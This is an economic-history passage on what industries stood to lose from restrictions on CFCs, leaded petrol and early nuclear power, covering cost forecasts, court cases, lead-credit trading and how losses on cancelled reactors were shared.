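The treaty's first cuts were easier for Europe than for the United States. McDonald (1989) pointed out in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* that other countries could meet them just by giving up CFC sprays, which Americans had already done.

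### Forecast and actual costs

Forecasts of what restrictions would cost varied enormously, largely because they covered different rules and periods.

| Forecast | Restriction | Place and period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alliance, 1987 | Freeze on CFCs | United States, 1988 to 2000 | $1 billion |
| EPA, 1988 | Freeze on CFCs | United States, to 2075 | $7–19 billion |
| EPA, 1988 | Halving CFCs and freezing halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers | United States, to 2075 | $21 billion |
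| National Academies, 1992 | Full CFC phase-out | United States, each year | $2.0 billion |
| National Academies, 1992 | Full CFC phase-out | World, each year | $6.3 billion |
| CEI, 1994 | Full phase-out by 1996, refrigeration and air conditioning only | United States, ten years | $44.5–99.4 billion |

The EPA gave its figures as present values in 1985 dollars, and for the $21 billion it assumed that industries would adopt new methods quickly. Most of that cost lay far in the future. The agency estimated that the cost up to 2000 would be $1.1 billion if a few important industries moved quickly and $2.9 billion if all of them were slow. The industry's figure of $1 billion, for a milder restriction, does not look obviously inflated by comparison.

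CEI's forecast works out at $4.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year, at least twice the National Academies' figure for the United States, although it covers fewer uses. The total includes $28 billion to $42 billion for servicing car air conditioners and up to $32.1 billion for extra electricity. The electricity estimate was especially uncertain, and CEI acknowledged that studies by the EPA, the Energy Department and the industry had found little or no increase in energy use. The National Academies, however, left out the cost of scrapping machines early.

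Evidence of the actual cost is piecemeal, but the substitutes did turn out to be expensive. By 1994 the main replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars cost at least $7 a pound, compared with less than $1 for CFC-12 before the limits. This was within the industry's forecast of five to ten times the price of CFCs. The National Academies had assumed only two to three times the price, and a team of experts convened by the EPA had suggested that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce.

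Users saved money mainly by avoiding the new chemicals. The electronics companies changed their methods, and 15 makers of foam food packaging agreed in 1988 to switch within the year to a less harmful compound that was already on sale. Their trade association expected no noticeable price increase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. These packaging makers used only about 2 per cent of American CFCs, and their products were among the easiest to change. But total demand also fell faster than DuPont had expected. The UNFCCC figures show that sales of CFC-12 dropped by 46 per cent between 1987 and 1990, years before the phase-out deadline.

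Owners of CFC chillers avoided much of the early scrapping they had feared. The United States had about 80,000 of these machines in the early 1990s, and an estimated 38,800 were still in use after 2002, according to Engineered Systems' *Economy Affects CFC Chiller Phaseout*. CFC production had stopped at the end of 1995, but owners could still use stockpiled or recycled refrigerant. Many could therefore wait until a chiller wore out to replace it, though they paid more for maintenance in the meantime.

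DuPont quickly revised its warnings. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry predictions. By October 1991 the company had set 1996 as its own deadline for ending CFC production, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

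These cases suggest that the most pessimistic forecasts were too high, but they cannot be added up to give a total because they leave out many small garages and shops. In Hammitt's comparison of forecast and actual prices, some forecasts were too high and others too low.

The main producers survived the change. DuPont had about 44 per cent of American fluorocarbon capacity in January 1995, based on figures for six companies in *Economic Assessment of the NIST Alternative Refrigerants Research Program* (Shedlick, Link and Scott, 1998). In 2013 the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, valued annual American sales of fluorocarbons and related goods and services at $158 billion in *Fluorocarbon Industry Contributes $158 Billion To U.S. Economy*. Like the $28 billion figure for the 1980s, that sum includes equipment as well as chemicals. It also reflects inflation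 and 25 years of economic growth, so it is weak evidence of how the phase-out itself affected the business.

### Paying developing countries to join

Industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, but consumption was growing quickly elsewhere. Developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. The 1987 treaty gave them ten extra years to comply and asked richer countries to help with subsidies, credits or aid, without specifying an amount. McDonald found that many developing countries were waiting for concrete offers before they joined.

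In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. It would pay the agreed extra costs for those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Governments set its initial budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. The larger sum was $80 million a year, little more than 1 per cent of the National Academies' forecast for the annual worldwide cost. The fund grew as the treaty covered more chemicals, and total contributions had passed $4 billion by 2019.

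The fund reduced what factories and governments in poorer countries stood to lose, much as Germany's payments did for coal companies, but it did not make these countries equal competitors in the new market. They had also asked for access to the technology for making substitutes. The final agreement did not force companies to license it, so DuPont and the other large producers could decide whether to share their methods. Smaller producers in developing countries were among the main losers.

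## Measuring the leaded-petrol business

The companies that made lead additives were small compared with the oil and car industries. American refiners bought roughly $400 million of additives in 1974. Replacing the lead cost more. In 1985, government economists expected the strictest limit to cost refiners about $600 million in its first full year. By then car makers needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters on their new cars. The additive makers still delayed the federal limits by several years and expanded their sales abroad.

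### What the additive makers earned

Ethyl, DuPont, PPG and Nalco made all the lead additives sold in the United States. Refiners used more than a billion pounds in 1974, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling on the four companies' pricing, *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984). In an earlier decision in the same dispute, *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al* (1981), Judge Barnes found that the main additive cost 35 cents a pound in 1960 and that a more expensive type cost about 43 cents by 1974. Annual sales were therefore roughly $400 million.

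Three years later they were at least $550 million. The table uses the minimum figures that Barnes recorded.

| Company | Lead additive sales, 1977 | Total sales, 1977 | Lead's approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl | Over $200 million | $1.2 billion | 17% |
| DuPont | Over $200 million | $9.4 billion | 2% |
| PPG | Over $75 million | $2.5 billion | 3% |
| Nalco | Over $75 million | $445 million | 17% |

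Refiners were already buying less lead additive by 1978, but its price had risen to about 73 cents a pound, partly because lead had become more expensive. The makers could charge more because nothing else raised octane, a fuel's resistance to knocking, as cheaply. Ethyl, one of the makers, calculated that a 10 per cent price increase would reduce consumption by only 4 per cent. At 1974 prices, the additive in an average gallon of petrol cost about half a cent.

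Profits are harder to establish, because Ethyl made lead additives and other chemicals in the same plants and did not divide the profit between them. In its annual report for 1972, Ethyl Corporation (1973) disclosed that lead additives made up 34 per cent of its sales, or about $215 million, and a "substantially higher" share of its operating profit. Ethyl's chemicals, including lead additives, earned $94 million of the company's $122 million profit. If lead additives were as profitable as its average chemical, they earned about $62 million. They therefore probably produced between half and three-quarters of the company's profit.

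Albemarle Paper reportedly paid General Motors and Standard Oil $200 million for Ethyl in 1962. Ethyl sold little besides lead additives at the time, so this price is the closest thing to a market value for a lead-additive business alone. Kovarik writes that profits from leaded petrol were in the billions by the 1950s, but he may be adding up many years or including what oil companies earned from the fuel. The figure cannot be the additive makers' yearly profits, because Ethyl and Albemarle together had sales of only about $250 million in 1962.

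The makers had little money tied up in their plants. Barnes found that about 80 per cent of production costs varied with output, and most of these were for raw materials. Ethyl could have added 75 million pounds of yearly capacity at its Houston plant for $10 million. At that rate, the four companies' 1974 capacity of about 1.3 billion pounds would have cost less than $200 million, though building it from scratch would have cost more.

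Ethyl also spent its earnings on other businesses, paying about $115 million in 1974 for a coal company and a packaging company. It reported record profits that year while fighting the lead limits in court.

### What refiners and drivers stood to lose

Six of the country's ten largest industrial companies were refiners. Without lead, refiners had to process crude oil further or blend in costlier ingredients such as alcohols. Further processing also used more crude for each gallon of petrol, so lead became more valuable to refiners as oil prices rose in the 1970s.

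*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated what refiners would pay for the EPA's last big cut in lead. The rule lowered the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. The economists used a computer model that found the cheapest way for American refineries to make the fuels customers wanted. They ran it under the old limit and the new one, and took the difference in refining costs as the cost of the rule.

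| Estimated effects in 1986 | $ million, 1983 prices |
|---|---|
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Savings on fuel | 187 |
| Savings on children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| **Benefits minus cost** | **7,213** |

The refining cost fell to $441 million by 1992, because drivers were going to buy less leaded petrol anyway. Most of the benefit came from reducing high blood pressure, which new research had linked to lead. The EPA did not rely on that research in setting the limit, because other scientists had not had time to examine it. The other benefits alone exceeded the cost by about $1.3 billion in 1986. The estimated benefit to children was probably too low, since it left out lasting damage that treatment and extra teaching could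 not reverse.

Drivers as a group would save more on exhausts, spark plugs, oil changes and fuel than refiners would spend, so unlike many owners of CFC equipment, they would save money overall even if refiners passed on the whole cost. Owners of older vehicles were a possible exception, because some tests showed that unleaded petrol could wear out their engines' valve seats under heavy loads. The EPA allowed 0.1 grams of lead to protect these engines, but the US Army had switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s without detecting any increase in valve trouble.

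Refiners' extra costs were larger than the additive makers' remaining sales. The Second Circuit cited an estimate that use would fall to 260 million pounds in 1985, worth about $190 million at 1978 prices. Even if the price had doubled since then, sales would have been well below the refiners' $608 million in extra costs. A study of only the additive makers would therefore leave out most of the money at stake in the 1985 rule.

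### Why the car makers' interest turned

Car makers once had good reason to defend leaded petrol. General Motors co-founded and part-owned Ethyl, and DuPont, which manufactured the additive, controlled General Motors at the time. In 1959 a court barred DuPont from voting its General Motors shares, and DuPont later disposed of them. After General Motors sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, it no longer shared in the additive's profits.

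The Clean Air Act of 1970 then gave car makers a reason to want unleaded fuel. To meet the pollution limits for 1975 models, most of them chose catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to help turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead fouls those metals. In the newer cars of the early 1980s, according to Schwartz and colleagues, lead damage to the converter raised hydrocarbon emissions by 500 per cent. Car makers therefore needed unleaded petrol to be available wherever their customers drove.

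Ethyl tried to interest car makers in its Lean Reactor engine design, which it said could meet the 1975 standards, but most chose converters instead. Many oil companies also went to court against the rule that made petrol stations sell an unleaded grade, as Judge Wright recorded in the 1974 case, but they lost.

The car makers' needs explain that rule better than they explain the limits on lead in leaded petrol. New cars with catalytic converters needed filling stations to sell one unleaded grade, but the amount of lead in fuel for older cars didn't affect them. The EPA based its early limits on health concerns. But even without those limits, converters would have shrunk the additive makers' market. DuPont predicted that sales of leaded petrol would fall from about 48 billion gallons in 1981 to about 15 billion in 1990 as drivers replaced their older cars.

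Converters gave the EPA a second legal reason to restrict lead, because the Clean Air Act allowed it to control additives that damaged pollution-control equipment as well as those that endangered health. A 1983 survey found that about 15.5 per cent of vehicles designed for unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was usually cheaper. Removing most of the lead would make leaded petrol more expensive to produce than unleaded, giving drivers less reason to use the wrong fuel.

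### The first fifty years

The additive makers had their greatest success while their business was still small. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who discovered the additive's effect, calculated that leaded fuel could win a fifth of the petrol market and earn $36 million a year. When the deaths of workers making the additive became front-page news in October 1924, the companies' sales were still far smaller than the future income they stood to lose.

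Several scientists had warned General Motors that the additive was dangerous before the deaths became public. The company's contract with the US Bureau of Mines for tests on animals exposed to exhaust let General Motors control when the results came out. The bureau reported in October 1924 that the danger of lead building up in the streets seemed remote. Kovarik writes that critics pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

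Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that no other available material could replace lead in petrol. Yet in 1921 he had driven a car fuelled by petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol to an engineers' meeting and praised the fuel, according to Jamie Kitman's investigation for The Nation in 2000. Kitman also found that DuPont, General Motors and Standard Oil paid for and controlled the research on leaded petrol's health effects for more than four decades. So after the Public Health Service declined to condemn leaded petrol in 1926, critics had to prove harm with little independent evidence.

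### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The four additive makers and a refiners' association sued to overturn the limits the EPA announced in November 1973. Their case depended on how much proof the agency needed. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), two of three D.C. Circuit judges sided with the companies. They held that the EPA had to show that lead from exhausts added a measurable amount to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the public.

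The full court then reheard the case, and in March 1976 it upheld the limits by five votes to four. The majority wrote in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls" and must sometimes act on conflicting evidence or almost none. In June, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The companies lost, but the first limit still took effect three years late, in January 1978. Refiners won further delays. The EPA suspended the first limit for refineries that together had more than three-quarters of national capacity, as long as they were trying to meet the next one. In 1979 it also postponed the next limit, because it feared petrol shortages. The EPA had planned that limit, an average of 0.5 grams per gallon, for January 1979, but it took effect in October 1980.

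A rough calculation shows how much a delay could be worth. Suppose that Ethyl earned $50 million a year from lead in the United States, and that the limits would cut this by 60 per cent in five equal yearly steps. The EPA expected lead use to fall by about that much. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, Ethyl's loss has a present value of about $135 million. If the cuts start three years later, the loss over the same ten years is about $72 million.

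The delay would save one company more than $60 million, far more than a lawsuit was likely to cost. The actual saving was probably smaller, because catalytic converters were already reducing sales. Still, the example shows why a company may fight a rule even when it expects to lose eventually.

### The limits of 1982 and 1985

The additive makers tried to reverse the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that opposed them. The EPA gave them some reason for hope in April 1981, when it announced plans to relax its emission standards for heavy trucks so that new trucks could run without converters and keep using leaded petrol. Barnes noted that such an exemption might hold demand for the additive at about 300 million pounds a year.

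The EPA also considered relaxing the lead limits themselves, but in October 1982 it tightened them. A court reviewed that reversal the following year (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). The old limit had applied to the average of all the petrol a refinery made, so as sales of unleaded petrol grew, refiners could put more lead in each leaded gallon and still meet it. With a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon, a refinery could use 1 gram in each leaded gallon if half its petrol was leaded, and 2 grams if only a quarter was. The new rule limited leaded petrol to an average of 1.1 grams per gallon, regardless of how much unleaded petrol the refinery made. It also phased out the looser limits for small refiners, some of whom had been using up to 2.65 grams.

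New evidence about children's health then led to the much lower limit of 1985. Schwartz and colleagues showed that lead in Americans' blood had risen and fallen with the amount in petrol, even from season to season. Petrol supplied about half the lead in people's blood during the 1970s. The economists predicted that in 1986 alone the new limit would keep 172,000 children below the level at which federal health officials recommended further tests and possible treatment.

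By then the additive makers had a smaller business to defend. PPG had stopped making the additive by early 1984, and Ethyl and DuPont had closed plants.

### How lead credits lowered refiners' costs

Some refineries could replace lead much more cheaply than others. From 1982 the EPA let them trade credits, so that one could exceed the lead limit if another stayed below it by the same amount. Refiners that used less lead than the limit allowed in 1985 could also save the difference as credits, to use or sell until the end of 1987.

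Suppose a modern refinery and an old one each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter. Replacing lead would cost the modern refinery 1 cent per gram and the old one 3.5 cents. In early 1985, when the limit is 1.1 grams per gallon, the modern refinery uses only 0.6 grams. This costs it $50,000 and earns it 5 million grams of credits, which it sells to the old refinery for 2 cents a gram, or $100,000.

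In 1986 the limit drops to 0.1 grams per gallon. The old refinery uses the credits to put 0.6 grams in each gallon and avoids $175,000 of extra processing. After paying for the credits it is $75,000 better off, and the modern refinery has made $50,000. Together they have saved $125,000 without using more lead in total than the limits allowed.

The saving in this example, 2.5 cents per gram, is close to the average the EPA expected. The agency predicted that refiners would bank 9.1 billion grams and save about $226 million, according to GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986). That saving was roughly a sixth of what the rule would otherwise have cost them up to the end of 1987. By September 1985, refiners had about 9 billion grams in the bank.

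Credits were especially useful to refiners with old equipment, who gained time to install new units and might otherwise have fought the limit harder. But the scheme depended on honest reporting, and GAO found that the EPA did not check refiners' figures for the lead they used or the petrol they made. One company admitted that, by overstating its production, it had used about 300 million grams more lead than the limits allowed.

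### Selling lead abroad

Ethyl started expanding overseas before the American limits took effect. Its chemical sales outside the United States grew from $86 million in 1972 to $150 million in 1974, and its operating profit on them rose from $21 million to $39 million. These figures include other chemicals, but the company reported growing lead sales and was building storage terminals in Asia, the Middle East and South America. It told shareholders that most other countries had not copied the American restrictions.

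Ethyl's main foreign rival was Octel, an England-based company formerly owned by five of the largest oil refiners. In 1993 and 1994 the two agreed that Ethyl would stop manufacturing lead additives and Octel would supply it with a limited amount, so Ethyl could keep selling them without running a plant. The FTC, the American competition regulator, objected that the agreement removed competition between the two companies, and it made them change the terms.

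Kitman reported in 2000 that some poorer countries were putting more lead in each gallon than had been typical in the West. Venezuela's state oil company sold only leaded petrol until 1999, and a study there found that 63 per cent of newborn babies had more lead in their blood than the US government considered safe. Countries where few cars had catalytic converters probably also faced less pressure from car makers to supply unleaded petrol. Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol in 2021, which was 35 years after the United States cut its limit to 0.1 grams per gallon.

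## Measuring early nuclear power

American electricity utilities sank well over $100 billion into nuclear power by 1990, more than any other industry examined here before AI. The makers of lead additives, by contrast, had little money tied up in their plants. The nuclear investment did more to protect finished plants than the industry's growth. Utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978, mainly because demand for electricity slowed and nuclear plants became very expensive, partly due to safety rules. Customers and taxpayers bore most of the losses on cancelled plants, which gave many utilities less reason to fight for those plants.

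### Orders and cancellations

The table groups yearly counts from the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966–1969 | 74 | 0 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1985 | 0 | 62 |
| 1986–2003 | 0 | 9 |

More than half of all reactor orders came in the five years to 1974. Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, a few months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

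The early cancellations were fairly cheap because most of those reactors were still only plans. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), builders had not started work on any of the reactors that utilities cancelled before 1980. Meanwhile, utilities were finishing plants they had ordered earlier, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 4.5 per cent in 1973 to 15.5 per cent in 1985. The industry's output was therefore still growing long after new orders had collapsed.

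### What the industry invested

The reactor makers took the first losses. In the 1950s and 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse built 21 plants at fixed prices. *Nuclear Follies* (Cook, 1985), a Forbes cover story, cites an estimate that these plants cost as much as $800 million more than intended. If that covers all 21, the average overrun was up to about $38 million. The makers then changed their contracts so that utilities paid a plant's full cost plus a fixed fee, which shifted the risk of overruns to the utilities.

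Utilities still expected to pay only $200 million to $300 million for each new plant. At those prices, the 224 reactors running or on order at the end of 1974 would have cost $45 billion to $67 billion in total. Utilities had spent much less by then. *Costs of nuclear power plants* (2012) gives the cost of two reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut, as $153 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971 and $487 in 1975. At those rates, the plants running at the end of 1974 had cost between $5 billion and $16 billion.

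The eventual cost was far higher. Utilities added about 40 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity between 1983 and 1990. Cook listed 35 unfinished projects. Only eight were likely to cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt, and the most expensive had reached $5,192. If the new plants averaged $2,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt, they cost $100 billion to $140 billion. The plants already running had a capacity of about 60 million kilowatts and had cost a quarter to a third as much per kilowatt. On these assumptions, the older plants cost roughly $40 billion to $70 billion, and the total was $140 billion to $210 billion. These sums mix dollars from different years and include interest during construction.

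Yearly spending is easier to establish for all power plants than for nuclear plants alone. Utilities' financing of all new plants rose from about $10 billion in 1970 to over $28 billion in 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. If utilities spread the cost of the newest reactors over ten years, they spent $10 billion to $14 billion a year on them, or between a third and a half of the 1982 figure. RMI (1985), an energy research group that opposed nuclear power, wrote that nuclear investment in 1982 was twice the total investment in the car, truck, iron and steel industries.

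The federal government also subsidised the industry, by more than $75 billion in 1983 dollars according to RMI, a critic of nuclear power. That figure is not limited to research. Much of the early money went on finding out what to build, and Gielecki and Hewlett, two government economists, describe heavy investment in many different reactor designs in the 1950s. The subsidies gave officials a reason to defend the technology, but utilities would not have lost that money if the programme had ended.

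### The money lost on cancelled plants

By the end of 1982 utilities had spent about $10 billion on 100 reactors that they later cancelled. The Energy Information Administration calculated that this was nearly 7 per cent of all they had spent on building power plants since 1972. Six of the reactors, which belonged to publicly owned utilities, accounted for $4.2 billion of the total.

Two of the six belonged to the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-west. It abandoned its fourth and fifth reactors in January 1982, when one was about a quarter built and the other about a sixth, and then defaulted on $2.2 billion of bonds. It also stopped work on two others. One was 60 per cent complete and had already cost $2.1 billion, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

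In 1984, utilities abandoned several plants that were further along in construction. The owners of Marble Hill in Indiana stopped building it halfway through, and Consumers Power abandoned the second reactor at Midland, Michigan, when it was 85 per cent complete. The $10 billion figure therefore understates the final losses on cancelled plants.

Finished plants could lose money too if they produced electricity at a higher cost than coal plants. The energy consultant Komanoff (1985) estimated that losses on the fifty or so reactors that utilities finished, cancelled or were still building after 1982 might reach $100 billion. The forecast depended on what other sources of electricity would cost in later decades.

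### Who paid for a cancelled plant

A publicly owned utility has no shareholders, so either its customers pay for a cancelled plant or its lenders go unpaid. For a utility with shareholders, state regulators decide how much of the cost it can add to electricity bills. They first ask whether the company spent the money prudently, including whether it cancelled the plant soon enough. They then decide how many years customers will have to pay off the prudently spent portion, and whether the company can earn a return on the unpaid balance.

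Allens Creek 1, a planned reactor in Texas, illustrates the calculation. Houston Lighting & Power had run up costs of $362 million when it cancelled the reactor in August 1982. Cook reported that the state regulator ruled the company should have cancelled it two years earlier, and that it disallowed $166 million of the costs. Customers had to pay the other $196 million over ten years, or $19.6 million a year. The company earned no return on the unpaid balance, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent those payments had a present value of $120 million.

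Taxpayers shared the loss, because a company that writes off a plant pays less tax. Suppose Houston could deduct the whole $362 million at once, at a tax rate of 50 per cent. It would save $181 million in tax, but would later pay tax worth $60 million in present value on its customers' repayments. Taxpayers would therefore lose $121 million, and shareholders would lose the $121 million that neither customers nor taxpayers covered.

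The table compares this decision with two alternatives.

| Present value of losses, $ million | Customers | Taxpayers | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator allows nothing | 0 | 181 | 181 |
| Texas decision | 120 | 121 | 121 |
| Regulator allows the full cost over ten years, with no return | 222 | 70 | 70 |

The tax figures are simplified, because part of the $362 million may have been an allowance for the cost of capital that the company could not deduct. The calculation also leaves out the shareholders' further loss when Texas penalized Houston by cutting the return it could earn on its other assets.

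Other states treated utilities very differently. New York consistently let them recover all their prudent spending, plus a return. Oregon and Wyoming allowed no recovery for the cancelled plants they considered, and Ohio's supreme court overruled a regulator that had tried to share the cost. But the Energy Information Administration found that at least one regulator had allowed partial recovery in 16 of the 21 cancellations it studied, most often over ten years. It calculated that in a typical such case investors bore about 28 per cent of the loss, customers 30 per cent and taxpayers 43 per cent. This estimate of the customers' share is lower than the one in the last row of the table, partly because regulators had passed on some of the company's tax savings during construction, which slightly lowered customers' bills.

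### How this affected utilities' resistance

Sharing the losses made it easier for a utility to cancel a plant. It could then claim the tax deduction and ask regulators to let it start charging customers for their share. If it kept building, it had to raise more money and might wait years before the plant earned anything.

The same arrangements weakened resistance to safety rules. Contractors recovered their costs however often the government changed the design, and utility managers expected regulators to pass those costs on to customers. When Michigan's regulator accused Detroit Edison of wasting money out of a "near-paranoid concern for environment and safety", the company's chairman happily accepted the charge. A CFC or petrol company selling in a competitive market would have found such spending harder to afford.

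Other rules encouraged utilities to keep building. State law in Ohio, Oregon and Missouri barred them from charging customers for a plant that never ran, so a company that had built a third or half of a reactor often raced to finish it. Accounting rules also favored continuing, because utilities could count an allowance for the cost of capital in an unfinished plant as income, although it brought in no cash. At Public Service of New Hampshire, this allowance was larger than the company's entire earnings, and cancelling the plant would have ended the allowance.

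Money already spent could not save a plant indefinitely and, as in the coal examples, was a poor guide to the stake at risk. The budget for the Zimmer reactor in Ohio rose from $240 million in 1969 to $1.7 billion by 1982. When its owners gave up in 1984, finishing it would have cost another $1.4 billion. By then the question was whether a working reactor would be worth that additional spending, and the owners also could not show that the existing work was safe.

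### Whether safety rules and protest ended the orders

The argument that restraint stopped the industry rests on rising construction costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, issued hundreds of new rules between 1978 and 1983, and some builders had to tear apart nearly finished plants to comply. After Three Mile Island, the agency stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes this to increasingly strict regulation, especially rule changes during construction.

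Local opponents also had some direct successes. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and state authorities later refused to certify six reactors. In 1989 GAO, Congress's audit office, gave strong public opposition and higher costs as the two reasons why utilities were not ordering reactors.

The rival explanation starts with a slowdown in demand for electricity. American electricity use grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, and many utilities assumed that this would continue. A utility has to double its capacity every ten years if demand grows at 7 per cent a year, but has 24 years to do so at 3 per cent. Growth averaged 2.6 per cent from 1973 to 1982, so utilities had ordered far more plants than they needed.

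Utilities were also running out of money. Almost 80 per cent of them had one of the two highest credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, but by 1981 less than a quarter did. Their shares sold for only 70 per cent of the value of their assets on paper, so issuing new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

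The utilities' explanations give some support to both sides. Utilities cited lower demand for 52 of the 100 reactors cancelled by 1982, financial limits for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 38. They often gave more than one reason, and never gave regulation as the only one. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covered all kinds of power plant, likewise listed slow regulation alongside weaker demand, difficulty raising money and construction problems.

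Cook thought the main problem was poor management. All the builders faced the same federal regulator, yet Duke Power finished a reactor for $932 per kilowatt while Long Island Lighting's Shoreham plant was costing more than five times as much. Some of the mistakes he described had nothing to do with strict rules, such as the contractor Bechtel installing a reactor backwards at San Onofre, in California.

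But the quality of management cannot explain why costs rose even at the best companies. Duke's plants from 1973 and 1974 cost $181 per kilowatt, and those it finished between 1985 and 1987 cost $1,703. General inflation accounts for some of the increase, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that even after adjusting for it, the cost of nuclear plants had risen more than fivefold between those completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s. The cost of coal plants, which faced new pollution rules, rose about threefold.

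The causes also made one another worse. A safety rule that delayed a plant cost much more when interest rates were high, because interest on the unfinished plant kept accumulating. Florida Power & Light built its second St. Lucie reactor in six years and paid $300 million in interest. Its project manager said that another two or three years would probably have added up to a billion dollars for the same physical plant.

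The timing suggests that demand and finance ended the boom. Orders collapsed in 1975, well before the many new rules that followed Three Mile Island. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, notes that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. But weak demand alone would have hurt coal plants just as much, and utilities cancelled nearly five times as much nuclear capacity as fossil-fuel capacity between 1972 and 1982. Nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build, partly because of regulation. Safety rules therefore probably did more to keep orders from returning than to end them, which makes the American case a weak example of restraint overcoming a large economic stake.

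### The state votes of 1976

Opponents of nuclear power tried to restrain it more directly in 1976. California's Proposition 15 would have limited nuclear plants unless they met strict conditions on safety, waste and liability. Utilities and reactor companies outspent the measure's supporters, and voters rejected it by about two to one in June. Six other states rejected similar measures that November.

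The industry's victory in California was incomplete, because the state's legislature passed a milder law the same year. It let existing plants run but blocked approval of new sites until the federal government solved the problem of nuclear waste. San Diego Gas and Electric cancelled its two Sundesert reactors partly because of the law, and Pacific Gas and Electric cancelled two more. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 1981, ruling that it dealt with economics and planning, not radiation, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983.

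Voters sometimes acted to limit their bills even where they had declined to restrict reactors. Oregon's voters rejected restrictions in 1976 but later passed Ballot Measure 9, which stopped utilities charging customers for plants that were not providing a service. The state's regulator relied on the measure when he refused to let two companies recover the cost of cancelled reactors from customers. He partly offset the companies' loss by letting them keep some unusual financial gains that would normally have gone to customers.

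### Whether investment predicts what countries did

If a large investment protects an industry, countries with more nuclear power should have been less willing to abandon it. The nuclear shares for France, Sweden and West Germany come from Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*.

| Country | Nuclear power in the mid-1980s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France | About half of electricity | Kept building, and later reached about 70% |
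| Sweden | Over 40% of electricity | Voted in 1980 for an eventual phase-out, but kept six of its twelve reactors |
| West Germany | Over 20% of electricity | Reunified Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |
| Italy | Four plants | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed them all by 1990 |
| Austria | One finished reactor, never started | Voted against starting it in 1978 |

France, Sweden, Italy and Austria fit the prediction fairly well. Austria gave up a whole plant, but it had no nuclear workforce running a large part of its electricity system. A year after Chernobyl, the anti-nuclear side in Italy won 70 to 80 per cent of the vote on each of three referendum questions.

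Sweden shows how investment can slow a restriction. In March 1980 Swedes voted on three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Parliament then allowed a programme of twelve reactors to be completed and set 2010 as the closing date, but later abandoned the deadline. Nuclear power still produced more than 40 per cent of the country's electricity decades after the vote.

France is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its investment in nuclear power came after the political decision to expand it. The country had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government adopted a huge building programme without a debate in parliament. Protesters had much less success there than elsewhere. The state's commitment to nuclear power explains the industry's size at least as well as the reverse.

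Germany is the main exception. AI Impacts notes that Angela Merkel's government had reversed an earlier phase-out, but decided to close the plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The country gave up working reactors that supplied a fifth or more of its electricity. Large investments made closure slower and more expensive in these countries, but a serious accident could still lead a government to close its plants.

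### What AI Impacts thinks countries gave up

AI Impacts estimates what countries lost by not using more nuclear power. For the United States, it assumes that under different regulation, nuclear plants could have produced electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. America uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. Switching a fifth of that, or 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year, compared with total electricity sales of about $400 billion. It would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and 20,000 early deaths from air pollution.

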